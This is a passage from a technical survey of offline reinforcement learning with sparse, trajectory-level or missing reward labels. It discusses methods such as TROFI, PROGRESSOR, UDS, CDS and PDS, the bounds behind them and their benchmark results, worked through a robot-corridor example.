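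$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)},$$

and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible.

If someone ranks 4-5-6 above 5-4-3, cells 4 and 5 appear in both sums and cancel. The comparison therefore only raises the dock's reward relative to cell 3 and gives no information about the charger. It also doesn't determine how large the gap should be, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

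TROFI trains on fragments cut from random points in two ranked runs, and each fragment gets the rank of its run. This gives more training examples, but some are ranked wrongly. For example, if the run 3-4-3-4-5-6 ranks above the run 1-2-3-4-5, the model may learn that the fragment 3-4-3 is better than 3-4-5.

Sestini and colleagues tested the method offline on 12 D4RL datasets and a navigation task in a 3D game. The D4RL column gives averages of their published scores.

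| Reward used for training | 12 D4RL datasets | 3D game |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 82.7 | 34.4 |
| TROFI, best share of ranked runs for each dataset | 84.8 | 34.5 |
| TROFI, half of the runs ranked | 82.3 | – |
| TROFI, 5% of the runs ranked | 80.3 | – |
| ORIL | 67.2 | 30.9 |
| The same reward everywhere | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Random rewards | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| No reward, imitation of all runs | 48.6 | 33.8 |

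TROFI's main reported score is higher than the true reward's, but it uses whichever share of ranked runs worked best on each dataset. When the same share is used for every dataset, TROFI averages between 80.0 and 82.3, depending on the share, which is slightly below the true reward. That is still a good result, especially since 5% of one dataset is only ten ranked runs. The game is a much weaker test of the learned reward, because imitation and a constant reward do almost as well there.

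The rankings also came from the true returns, not from people. Players or designers might disagree with each other, or rank runs by something the recorded state doesn't contain.

To understand why a learned reward sometimes beats the true one, Sestini and colleagues measured how well the learned Q-values correlate with the discounted rewards that followed on four datasets. On medium-quality data for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the correlation was 0.56 with TROFI's reward and 0.14 with the true reward, and TROFI scored 55.1 against 48.2. For a simulated walker, the true reward had both the higher correlation (0.53 against 0.45) and the higher score. The link between correlation and score was weaker on the other two datasets. On one of them, the correlations were almost identical, but TROFI scored 21 points higher.

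Another test on HalfCheetah used the true reward but rescaled it to look more like TROFI's, and performance improved. Rescaling by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are better, so the gain must come from values being easier to learn. A high score therefore doesn't show that a learned reward is closer to what the designer wants.

In the same study, Sestini and colleagues measured how often the Q-function rates an expert's action above a random one. The results range from 0% to 26% with either reward, below the 50% that guessing would give. The policies seem to work because TD3+BC keeps them near the recorded actions. A learner that relies more on its Q-values would have less of this protection.

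### When one label per run is enough

Suppose the log records only whether each run delivered: 0 for 1-2-3-4, 1 for 4-5-6 and 0 for 5-4-3. If no cell has a negative reward, the two failures imply that cells 1 to 5 each have reward 0, and the success then implies that the dock has reward 1. These three labels are enough to infer the reward of every cell, whereas the single ranking above gave only one inequality.

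Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how far this extends to noisy labels and long runs. In their basic setting, a run has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and its only label is a noisy total. Their algorithm, OPAC, looks for step rewards whose sums match the labels, and at the same time for a value function that fits those rewards and is pessimistic about poorly covered actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labelled runs that suffices for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is

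$$n \approx \frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is the coverage ratio of the best policy. The result assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the candidate value functions are rich enough.

No method can do much better in general. Ren and Xie construct a family of problems with two actions, predictable moves and a coverage ratio of at most 2, and prove that any learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With a reward at every step, the lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the length of the runs therefore multiplies the bound by 16 instead of 8, because the learner sees only a single noisy total for all the steps.

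Comparisons between pairs of runs give the same dependence on $H$ and coverage, multiplied by constants that depend on how people choose. The proof assumes that people choose according to the formula TROFI uses. The constants matter in practice because the size of a difference in return can be inferred only from how often people choose the run with the lower return. Under the formula, they do so 0.005% of the time when the returns differ by 10.

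Tasks in which every step has to go right can require far more data. One example is a lock with $H$ switches, each with two positions, that opens only for one combination. The log contains random attempts, each labelled "opened" or "did not open". Each position of each switch appears in about half of the attempts, so the coverage ratio is only 2, but almost no attempt opens the lock. Ren and Xie prove that the number of attempts needed grows as $2^H$. With 20 switches, getting the expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 attempts.

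Reaching a goal set is the easier kind of task because the return is a sum that includes at most one reward of 1. "Deliver without ever bumping the cargo" is the harder kind if the state doesn't record bumps. Adding a record of bumps to the state would make the task an ordinary goal, but the log would then have to include enough runs that were still free of bumps near the end.

### Progress from the order of frames

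Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, turn the order of a video's frames into labels. They take a starting frame $i$, a goal frame $g$ and a frame $j$ between them from an expert's video, and define the progress at $j$ as

$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}.$$

A network takes the three images as input and predicts a normal distribution over progress. The reward is the mean of this distribution minus 0.4 times its entropy, so frames with uncertain predictions get a lower reward. In a video of the run 1-2-3-4-5-6, cell 4 has a progress of 0.6. The same cell has a progress of 0.33 in a video of 3-4-5-6, so the network also needs the starting image.

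Treating later frames as closer to success is correct along a shortest route in a predictable environment, since the value $\gamma^T$ rises with every step. It can also work better than measuring distance. If the robot must fetch a key from cell 1 before entering the dock, it counts the trip away from the dock as progress, provided the image shows whether the robot has the key.

An unnecessary detour makes the progress labels inconsistent. In the run 3-2-3-4-5-6, cell 2 has a progress of 0.2, while cell 3 has 0 on the first visit and 0.4 on the second. Both visits to cell 3 produce the same image, so the network's best prediction for it is the average, 0.2. This is the same as the label for cell 2, so the robot's predicted progress doesn't fall when it moves back there. Waiting also gives identical images different labels. It does the most harm when the task requires it, as with a kettle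 that looks the same before and after it boils.

A video that ends in failure can mislead the model, depending on how the goal is specified. Suppose a robot moves through cells 3, 4 and 5, then turns back to cell 4 before reaching the dock. If the last frame serves as the goal image, the model learns about progress towards cell 4, which is harmless. But if the goal is given as the instruction "deliver to the dock", the model learns that stopping in cell 4 completes the delivery.

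REDS, presented at ICLR 2025, relies less on timing. People divide the videos into subtasks, such as "grasp the leg" and "insert the leg" in furniture assembly, and these segments provide the target for the reward. Training minimises the EPIC distance, a measure of how much two rewards differ. A pause within a subtask then no longer looks like the completion of the next one. The method requires extra annotation, and the model has to recognise which subtask the robot is in while it acts.

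### What failed runs add

A reward model trained only on successful videos has no examples of failure. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng et al., 2024) gives an example with a robot arm that has to pick up a cube. A model trained only on the order of frames gave a high value to an image of the arm in the right final pose with the cube still on the table. The pose and the lifted cube appear together in all the successful videos, so the model could learn the order of frames without using the cube's position. An agent that maximises such a reward tends to find the pose first, because it is easier to reach than the real goal.

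Goal-Contrastive Rewards adds two terms to the loss of an existing method, VIP, which learns how similar an image is to a goal image from the order of frames:

$$L = L_{\text{VIP}} + \mathbb{E}\big[-\omega_1 S(g,g') + \omega_2 S(g,g_{\text{neg}})\big].$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of two images, and $g$ and $g'$ are final frames of successful videos. The image $g_{\text{neg}}$ is from the end of a recent episode that the agent failed. The first new term raises the similarity between successful endings, and the second lowers the similarity between successful and failed endings. The agent's reward is the sparse success reward plus the increase in similarity from one step to the next. Rewarding the similarity itself, rather than its increase, worked about as well on easy tasks but clearly worse on hard ones.

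All of the training was online. In simulation, the method learned to pick up a cube in two environments and to move a can in all four training runs. It learned to stack blocks in one of four. VIP alone solved only one of the four tasks, even when it also trained on the agent's new episodes. The improvement therefore came from the explicit contrast with failed endings rather than from more video alone. Real robots learned to open a drawer, pick up a soft toy and open a kettle within one to two hours.

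This approach requires knowing which episodes failed. That information came from the simulator in simulated experiments and from image-recognition models on the real robots. PROGRESSOR doesn't need it because it treats all of the agent's own episodes as inferior. During online training, it lowers the predicted progress for frames from these episodes towards 0.9 times the current prediction, while continuing to train on expert videos.

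Ayalew and colleagues tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 expert videos for each. The method did better than five others on most tasks, and lowering the predictions helped most with opening a door and hammering a nail. On the simplest task, reaching a position, the return rose quickly and then declined. They think this happened because the method kept penalising the agent after it had become good. ORIL has the same problem with false negatives, since successful episodes count as failures when nobody labels them.

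An offline agent can't generate new failures, so the log has to contain them. Ayalew and colleagues also ran an offline experiment with a real robot arm, in which half the demonstrations failed. They trained the reward model on videos of people in kitchens, with none of the robot's tasks, and report better results than with other video-based rewards. If someone marks the failed runs in a log, the final frames of those runs could also serve as the kind of negative examples that Biza and colleagues use. But these frames would only cover mistakes the recorded robot made, and a new policy may make others.

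### General-purpose reward models for robots

Developers have begun to train a single large model to judge how well different robots perform many tasks, given a video and an instruction. Since most robot datasets contain mainly successes, several of these models learn from artificial failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes the main techniques. ReWiND (2025) plays a successful video forwards and then backwards, so that progress rises and then falls. RoboReward pairs a video with an instruction that the robot does not fulfil, or cuts the video short.

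Each technique addresses a different mistake. Rewinding 4-5-6 into 4-5-6-5-4 teaches the model that leaving the dock undoes the delivery. But a rewound video contains only images from a successful run, so it never shows the arm in the right pose without the cube. Changing the instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise a poor attempt at the right task.

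*RoboReward* (2026) tests 22 models that can interpret video. Each rates the progress at the end of an episode from 1 to 5. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the smallest average error, 0.665 points, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini with 0.691. But its accuracy varied widely between datasets. On data from a pair of robot arms working together, its average error was 1.394 points. On another subset it came eighth with 0.890, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 0.495. A designer therefore can't use the overall ranking to tell which model to trust with an unfamiliar robot.

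Robometer, another model from 2026, learns from comparisons between whole runs as well as from the progress of single frames. Comparisons make failed runs easier to use, because a person can judge that one run went worse than another without deciding how much progress each frame shows. *Robometer* (2026) evaluates the model on tasks and robots that were not in its training data. In one failed run, RoboReward's progress estimates remained high. In one successful run, only Robometer detected the success. Robometer's developers chose both examples, which illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

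For offline learning, the most harmful mistake is to accept a failure as a success. If 10% of the runs in a log succeed, and a model accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, half of the runs it accepts are failures. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) checks for this mistake on about 10,000 recorded runs with known outcomes from each of four groups of simulated tasks. It reports precision (the share of accepted runs that succeeded) separately from recall (the share of successes that the model accepted). An average error like RoboReward's combines accepted failures with missed successes.

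## Filling in missing rewards: zero labels and predicted labels

Suppose someone has labelled the corridor run 4-5-6, with a reward of 1 for the dock in cell 6 and 0 for cells 4 and 5, but hasn't labelled the runs 1-2-3-4 and 5-4-3. An agent that trains only on the labelled run has no data on cells 1 to 3, so it can't learn to deliver from there. To use the other two runs, the designer has to fill in their rewards.

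### Giving every unlabelled transition a zero

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fill in missing rewards without a reward model. They keep the known rewards, give each unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward (here 0), and train an ordinary offline learner on all the data. They call this unlabelled data sharing, or UDS.

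In the corridor, all the added zeros are correct, because neither unlabelled run reaches the dock. Bellman backups carry the dock's value back to cell 1 through the unlabelled moves, just as they would with the true reward.

Yu and colleagues compared UDS with several alternatives, all using conservative Q-learning. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The AntMaze and hopper agents trained on 10,000 labelled expert transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The numbers are D4RL scores for the hopper and percentage success rates for the other tasks.

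| Task (unlabelled data) | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | Predicted rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium (runs to other places) | 17.2 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large (runs to other places) | 0.7 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Hopper (random) | 77.1 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper (medium quality) | 77.1 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
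| Door opening (other tasks) | 14.5 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Door closing (other tasks) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 54.0 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Drawer opening (other tasks) | 16.0 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 13.3 | 55.1 |
| Drawer closing (other tasks) | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 50.3 | 98.8 |

The medium AntMaze result is the most striking, but this task is probably an easy case for zero labels. The robot in the unlabelled data was heading for places other than the test goal, so most of the zeros were probably correct. With the true rewards, the score is only 83.1, which suggests that the gain over 17.2 came from the additional moves.

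Adding medium-quality data with zero labels lowers the hopper score from 77.1 to 64.4. The true rewards, shown in the last column, give almost the same score, 64.6, so the drop seems to come from adding mediocre transitions to expert ones rather than from wrong rewards.

Door closing is a harder test of the labels. The door starts out closed in the other tasks, so 99.2% of the unlabelled data count as successes and nearly all the zeros are wrong. UDS succeeds only 12.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the true rewards, although both results vary greatly between training runs. Drawer closing has almost as high a proportion of wrong zeros (91.6%), but it has 152,000 labelled transitions, which are enough on their own, while door closing has only 2,000.

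### What wrong zeros do to the policy

Suppose the log contains four arrivals at the dock, and only one is labelled. A tabular estimate would average one 1 and three zeros, giving the dock a reward of 0.25. In general, the estimated reward for a state-action pair with true reward $r(s,a)$ is about $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $f(s,a)$ is the labelled share of its occurrences.

If someone labels a random sample of the log, the labelled fraction $f$ is about the same everywhere. All rewards then shrink by the same factor, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the learner becomes more cautious, because any penalty for leaving the data is now larger relative to the rewards. At $f = 0.25$, it is four times as large.

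The ranking can change if $f$ varies. Suppose the designer would accept a delivery at either end of the corridor, and the log contains moves in both directions. If only arrivals in cell 6 have labels, then from cell 2 the trip to cell 6 has a learned value of 0.656 and the trip to cell 1 has a value of 0. A robot in cell 2 therefore walks four steps right instead of one step left.

Yu and colleagues derive a bound that includes this cost. They compare the learned policy $\pi$ with $\beta$, the average behaviour in the combined data. With high probability, $\pi$ earns at least as much as $\beta$, plus a term for the improvement that offline learning makes, minus reward bias and sampling error. The reward bias is

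$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

The product $(1-f)\,r$ is the reward that the zero labels remove. It raises the bias in cells that the learned policy visits less often than the recorded robot did, such as cell 1 in the example. In cells that the policy visits more often, the zeros hide some of its success, and the term lowers the bias.

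The sampling error comes from having too few transitions to know where actions lead. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of transitions at the states the policy visits, and grows as the policy departs further from the data. It also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, while the reward bias grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the first factor by 100 and the second by 10. This is why Yu and colleagues expect zero labels to help most on long tasks with few labelled transitions and many unlabelled ones.

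Hu and colleagues object that the average label error under UDS doesn't go away with more data. With $N_0$ labelled and $N_1$ unlabelled transitions, the error is $N_1/(N_0+N_1)$ times the average reward of the unlabelled ones. But when the labelled transitions are a random sample, even a large average error doesn't change the ranking of policies.

### The quality of the unlabelled data

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the quality of both hopper datasets. Each agent had 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones.

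| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |

In the third row, the only positive rewards are for random movement, and all the expert transitions have a reward of 0. The agent still learns to hop almost as well as the expert. It can't have learned from these rewards that the expert's behaviour was better. More likely, conservative Q-learning keeps the policy close to the data, most of which come from an expert. Li and colleagues also got good policies from wrong rewards, and their results depended on pessimism and the data in a similar way.

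Wrong zero labels hurt performance in the last row, where the score is 9.9 with them and 38.9 with the true rewards. Yu and colleagues explain that the medium-quality data already cover a fair range of states, so adding random data does little to offset the reward bias.

The amount of data matters too. With random labelled data and only 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, UDS scored 10.0, while training with the true rewards scored 71.9. With 100,000 expert transitions, the scores rose to 81.8 and 96.3.

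In a further test on Meta-World, Yu and colleagues filtered the unlabelled data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it consisted of successes, all of which UDS would label as failures. The average success rate of the learned policies was 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4% respectively. More of the labels were wrong, but the agent had more good behaviour to copy. The filtering may also have changed the amount of data. The success rate for door closing was 0% in all three versions.

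### Reweighting the unlabelled data

Instead of correcting the labels, the designer can give less weight to transitions that seem unhelpful. Yu and colleagues do this with conservative data sharing (CDS), an earlier method for data with known rewards. It compares the Q-value of each unlabelled transition with a threshold taken from the labelled ones:

$$w(s,a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - q_L}{\tau}\right),$$

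where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes, and $q_L$ is the median Q-value of the labelled transitions in the single-task experiments. A transition at the threshold has a weight of 0.5. The labels remain zero, and the learner recomputes the weights as its Q-values change.

In the theory behind CDS, the reward bias is smallest when each state-action pair appears in the data in proportion to $\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)}$, where $d_L$ is its frequency in the labelled data and $d^\pi$ is its frequency under the learned policy. The best transitions to include are therefore common in both. Estimating how often a policy visits each state is hard offline, so CDS uses Q-values as a rough substitute.

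This substitute can favour the wrong transitions. In the corridor, the unlabelled move from cell 5 back to cell 4 has a Q-value of 0.729, while the move from cell 1 to cell 2 has 0.590. CDS therefore gives more weight to the useless step back than to a step the robot needs to deliver from cell 1. A table of values would still learn both moves, but a neural network might fit the move from cell 1 to cell 2 less well.

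Even so, CDS+UDS matches or clearly improves on plain UDS in most of the experiments. On the large AntMaze maze, it raises the score from 33.1 to 47.1. With medium-quality hopper data, it removes the harm caused by sharing data. Yu and colleagues also tested ten tasks in which a robot arm lifts or places objects using camera images. Training on the labelled data alone gave a success rate of 60.8%. Adding data with zero labels raised this to 67.3%, and reweighting that data raised it to 75.0%. True rewards gave 66.4% without reweighting and 74.8% with it, so choosing the right transitions mattered more on these tasks than knowing their rewards.

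Reweighting also improved returns on a simulated walking task with dense rewards. CDS+UDS had an average return of 1,029, compared with 927 for the labelled data alone. Yu and colleagues describe plain UDS as an improvement too, but its average return was 797.

### Predicting the missing rewards

Reward prediction fits a model $\hat r(s,a)$ to the labelled transitions and uses it to label the others. In principle it should do better than UDS, because it can detect unlabelled successes. For example, if another run ended at the dock, a good model would give that arrival a reward of 1.

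The model may have to label states unlike any it trained on. The labelled run 4-5-6, for example, contains no data on cells 1 to 3. Yu and colleagues suspect that poor generalisation to such states explains the scores of 0.0 on AntMaze. On the hopper with medium-quality unlabelled data, doubling the labelled expert transitions to 20,000 raised the score of reward prediction from 51.7 to 96.7, but it also raised the score of UDS from 64.4 to 99.2.

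Reward prediction did best on door closing, with a success rate of 99.3%. But a model that predicted success for every unlabelled transition would have been right 99.2% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model could recognise a closed door.

### Why the policy finds overestimated rewards

Suppose the predictor is correct everywhere except in cell 3, where it returns 0.2 instead of 0. If a robot starts there and shuttles between cells 3 and 4 forever, its return is 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05. If it delivers, the episode ends with a return of 0.2 + 0.729 ≈ 0.93, so the best policy under the predicted reward never delivers. If the predictor returned −0.2 in cell 3 instead, the robot's route wouldn't change.

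Overestimated rewards are more dangerous than underestimated ones because the learner favours whatever looks best, as it does with Q-values. Such an error becomes more likely as the predictor has to label more states.

The same explanation follows from the bound. For a predictor, the factor $(1-f)\,r$ in the reward bias becomes $r - \hat r$, which is negative wherever the prediction is too high. The learned policy visits those states more often than the recorded robot did, so $d^\beta - d^\pi$ is negative there too. Their product is positive and adds to the loss. Zero labels can't cause this kind of error because they never overestimate a reward.

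*SERL* (2024), a paper on software for training real robots, describes the same problem for rewards from image classifiers. The classifier estimates the probability $p(e \mid s)$ that the image $s$ shows a completed task, and the reward is $\log p(e \mid s)$. A policy that maximises this reward may find images that fool the classifier.

### Classifiers that learn from success examples

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduced VICE, which corrects such errors during online training. It starts with examples of success, then alternates between training a classifier to separate them from the states that the current policy visits and training the policy on the updated reward. If the policy reaches a state that is wrongly classified as a success, that state becomes a negative example in the next round.

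The paper compared VICE with a classifier trained only once, on success states and states from a random policy. Both worked in a simple maze, but the fixed classifier failed on two other tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one where an arm had to push an object. VICE did much better on both. The original version of VICE required the user to supply actions as well as states for the success examples. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls this requirement unnatural and removes it.

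*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) presents recursive classification of examples (RCE), which has no separate reward model. Its classifier $C(s,a)$ estimates whether the policy will succeed in the future. The target is 1 for success examples. For other transitions it is

$$y = \frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}, \qquad w = \frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')},$$

where $w$ gives the odds of success after the next step. Rearranging the formula shows that the target odds are $\gamma w$, so the odds fall by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from success. If the next state's odds are 4 to 1, the current state's target is 3.6 to 1. This works much like a Bellman backup and tells the policy directly which actions to prefer.

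VICE and RCE were designed to collect new trajectories as they learn. Yu and colleagues' offline versions use the unlabelled data as negative examples, which creates the same false negatives as in ORIL. Both scored 0.0 on the two AntMaze tasks. On Meta-World, VICE averaged 21.5% and RCE 0.7%. These results show that the methods don't transfer easily to offline data, but they are not a fair test of the originals, because an offline agent can't visit the states that its classifier gets wrong and add them to the training set.

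### Training only on successes

The designer may have no negative examples at all, as with context-goal pairs. Suppose a classifier trains only on success states, with the usual loss

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{successes}}\big[\log \hat r(s)\big].$$

A network that returns 1 for every input achieves the lowest possible loss, 0. Squared error has the same problem. A network could also return 1 for the successes and 0 for everything else, but its loss would be no lower. More success examples don't help, because a constant output of 1 fits them all.

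In the corridor, such a network would label every cell as a dock. If reaching the real dock ends the episode, a constant reward of 1 gives longer episodes a higher return, so the best policy is never to deliver, even though the predictor makes no errors on its training data.

To prevent this collapse, the designer needs some evidence of what doesn't count as success. Treating the unlabelled states as failures provides that evidence but brings back the false negatives.

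### Lowering uncertain predictions

Provable Data Sharing (PDS), the method of Hu and colleagues, lies between zero labels and plain prediction. It trains several reward networks from different starting points on the same labelled data. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the mean of their predictions and $\sigma(s,a)$ the standard deviation, the reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\{\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\}.$$

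The networks' predictions should be similar for states like those in the labelled data and vary more for unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks predict 0.92, 0.95, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95 for one state. The mean is 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.019, so with $k = 1$ the reward is about 0.91. For another state, they predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the reward is about 0.18.

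With $k = 0$, the method gives plain prediction, and with a very large $k$ it gives zeros wherever the networks disagree. The right value depends on the task. If the uncertain state is cell 3, a reward of 0.18 is still too high, because shuttling between cells 3 and 4 returns 0.97, more than the 0.91 from delivering. At $k = 2$, the reward is 0 and the robot delivers.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues use a stricter formula that sets $k$ automatically. It starts from the lowest of ten predictions, which is already about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and then subtracts $k\sigma$ with

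$$k = 25 \cdot \frac{\max(\bar\mu_L - \bar\mu_U,\, 0)}{|\bar\mu_L| + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar\mu_L$ and $\bar\mu_U$ are the average predicted rewards on the labelled and unlabelled data, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.4, $k$ is 5. If the unlabelled data appear better than the labelled data, $k$ is 0. This makes sense when they really are better, but if the networks overestimate rewards across the unlabelled data, the penalty shrinks just when it is needed.

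PDS also relies on the networks' predictions differing when they are wrong. If all ten networks train only on successes and return 1 everywhere, the standard deviation of their predictions is 0, and PDS keeps the wrong reward of 1.

### What more unlabelled data can improve

In Hu and colleagues' two-term bound, unlabelled data reduce the dynamics error (the uncertainty about where actions lead) but not the reward bias. Suppose the designer has 1,000 labelled transitions and adds 99,000 unlabelled ones with equally good coverage. The bound on the dynamics error falls to a tenth of its former value, but halving the bound on the reward bias would still take 4,000 labelled transitions in total.

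As in Yu and colleagues' analysis, the dynamics error grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the reward bias with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Unlabelled data are therefore most useful on long tasks. Hu and colleagues also construct a worst-case dataset for which the bound is exact, so their method can't have a much better guarantee without further assumptions.

The bound can also be far too cautious. If every corridor cell has its own reward parameter, the labelled run 4-5-6 provides no information about the rewards in cells 1 to 3, and the bound on the reward bias is infinite. But with a large enough penalty, PDS gives those cells a reward of 0, which happens to be correct, so the robot delivers.

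### How PDS compares in experiments

Hu and colleagues used IQL as the learner to compare the methods. The table below shows averages of their published scores. The hopper and the two-legged walker each have five combinations of labelled and unlabelled data, with 50,000 labelled transitions.

| Tasks | Zero labels | Predicted rewards | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 46.0 | 63.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 |
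| Walker | 49.4 | 64.0 | 75.2 | 54.0 |
| Four Meta-World tasks (return) | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |
| Medium AntMaze, four datasets | 13.5 | 29.0 | 41.2 | – |

PDS has the highest average in every row, but its lead over reweighted zero labels (CDS+UDS) is small. CDS+UDS averages 38.0 on AntMaze. PDS scores clearly higher than CDS+UDS on one of the four datasets, 53.2 to 33.3, and lower on another, 29.2 to 37.2.

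Yu and colleagues found the opposite order for the two older methods, reporting average success rates on Meta-World of 56.4% for zero labels and 41.0% for reward prediction. The change of learner from conservative Q-learning to IQL may explain part of the reversal. For the hopper with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, UDS scores 4.3 in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 95.9 in Yu and colleagues', which used a different learner and ten times as many expert transitions. Neither study therefore settles whether zero labels are better than predicted ones in general.

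PDS often scores higher than training on the true rewards. On the walker task with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, PDS scores 101.4, compared with 15.8 for the true rewards. Predicted rewards can't be more correct than the true ones, so they must be easier for IQL to learn from, much as Sestini and colleagues found with TROFI.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether plain prediction would match PDS if it were better tuned. They varied the size of the network, the length of training and the number of networks on four datasets, and concluded that PDS generally remained better. But the PDS scores in this comparison are higher than in the main results. With expert labelled data and random unlabelled data, PDS scores 77.6 on the walker here and 39.5 in the main results, and 61.5 and 42.7 on the hopper.

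| Labelled and unlabelled data | Best tuned prediction | PDS, main results | PDS, tuning comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert and random | 39.6 | 39.5 | 77.6 |
| Walker, random and expert | 101.2 | 101.4 | 105.1 |
| Hopper, expert and random | 39.4 | 42.7 | 61.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 92.3 | 92.3 | 93.8 |

Tuned prediction performs about as well as PDS did in the main results. But it needs different settings for each dataset, and a designer who can't test policies has no reliable way to find them. PDS used the same settings throughout, which may be its main practical advantage.

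### Pessimism about rewards alone

PDS still needs an offline learner that is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cautious reward estimate can be enough given plenty of unlabelled data. The method estimates a lower bound for the reward of each state-action pair, then runs a standard learner without further penalties.

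Zhu and colleagues were motivated by deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain. The device records neural signals every second, but the reward, a measure of how slowly the patient moves, arrives only every 120 seconds. The device also has little computing power, so a simple method is valuable. They report that the learned policy achieved a higher cumulative reward for patients.

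A 3×3 grid task illustrates the approach. The agent has two steps to reach a corner. The 120 labelled transitions come from a nearly optimal policy and the unlabelled ones from random movement. The lower bound gave clearly better results than the plain prediction. The advantage shrank when the labelled data included more random actions, because fewer cases were then unfamiliar to the predictor. A version given the exact effects of every action did slightly better still, but the gap soon closed as the amount of unlabelled data grew.

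The guarantee requires the labelled data to cover the best policy, and the labelled and unlabelled data together to cover every policy. Random movement on a small grid meets the second requirement, but the corridor log doesn't because it has no leftward move from cell 2 or 3. A learner that is pessimistic only about rewards could overestimate the value of those moves, even with a perfect label for every cell.

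### Choosing which transitions to label

If only labels can reduce the reward bias, the designer should label the rewards that matter most. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies how to choose them with zero labelling as the learning rule, so each new label affects only the states that received it. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, instead use the labels to train a PDS reward model, so one label can also improve predictions for similar states.

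They bound the policy's loss by a term that depends only on the recorded transitions and another that depends on the labels:

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward. Uncertainty matters only in states that the best policy visits. In the corridor, suppose each cell has its own reward parameter and every delivery starts in cell 3. Labelling cells 1 and 2 would then do nothing for this term, however uncertain their rewards are.

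If the best policy spends a share $d$ of its time in a cell with $n$ labels, another label there lowers the average squared uncertainty by $d/((n+1)(n+2))$. The first label lowers it by $d/2$, the second by $d/6$ and the tenth by $d/110$. Labelling several cells along the route is therefore usually better than labelling one cell repeatedly.

The designer doesn't know the best policy in advance, so the method, SURE, estimates which states that policy would visit. In each round, it trains a policy on the current rewards and treats the transitions with the highest values as temporary targets. It then searches for transitions that lead to those targets and have uncertain rewards, and requests one label. Zhang and colleagues report results close to those with a full set of rewards after only a few labels. The choice of what to label still depends partly on the current reward model, which may direct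 the search towards the wrong states early on. Choosing transitions only by their uncertainty would avoid that dependence, but could waste labels on states that no good policy visits.

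## Combining trajectories with examples of success

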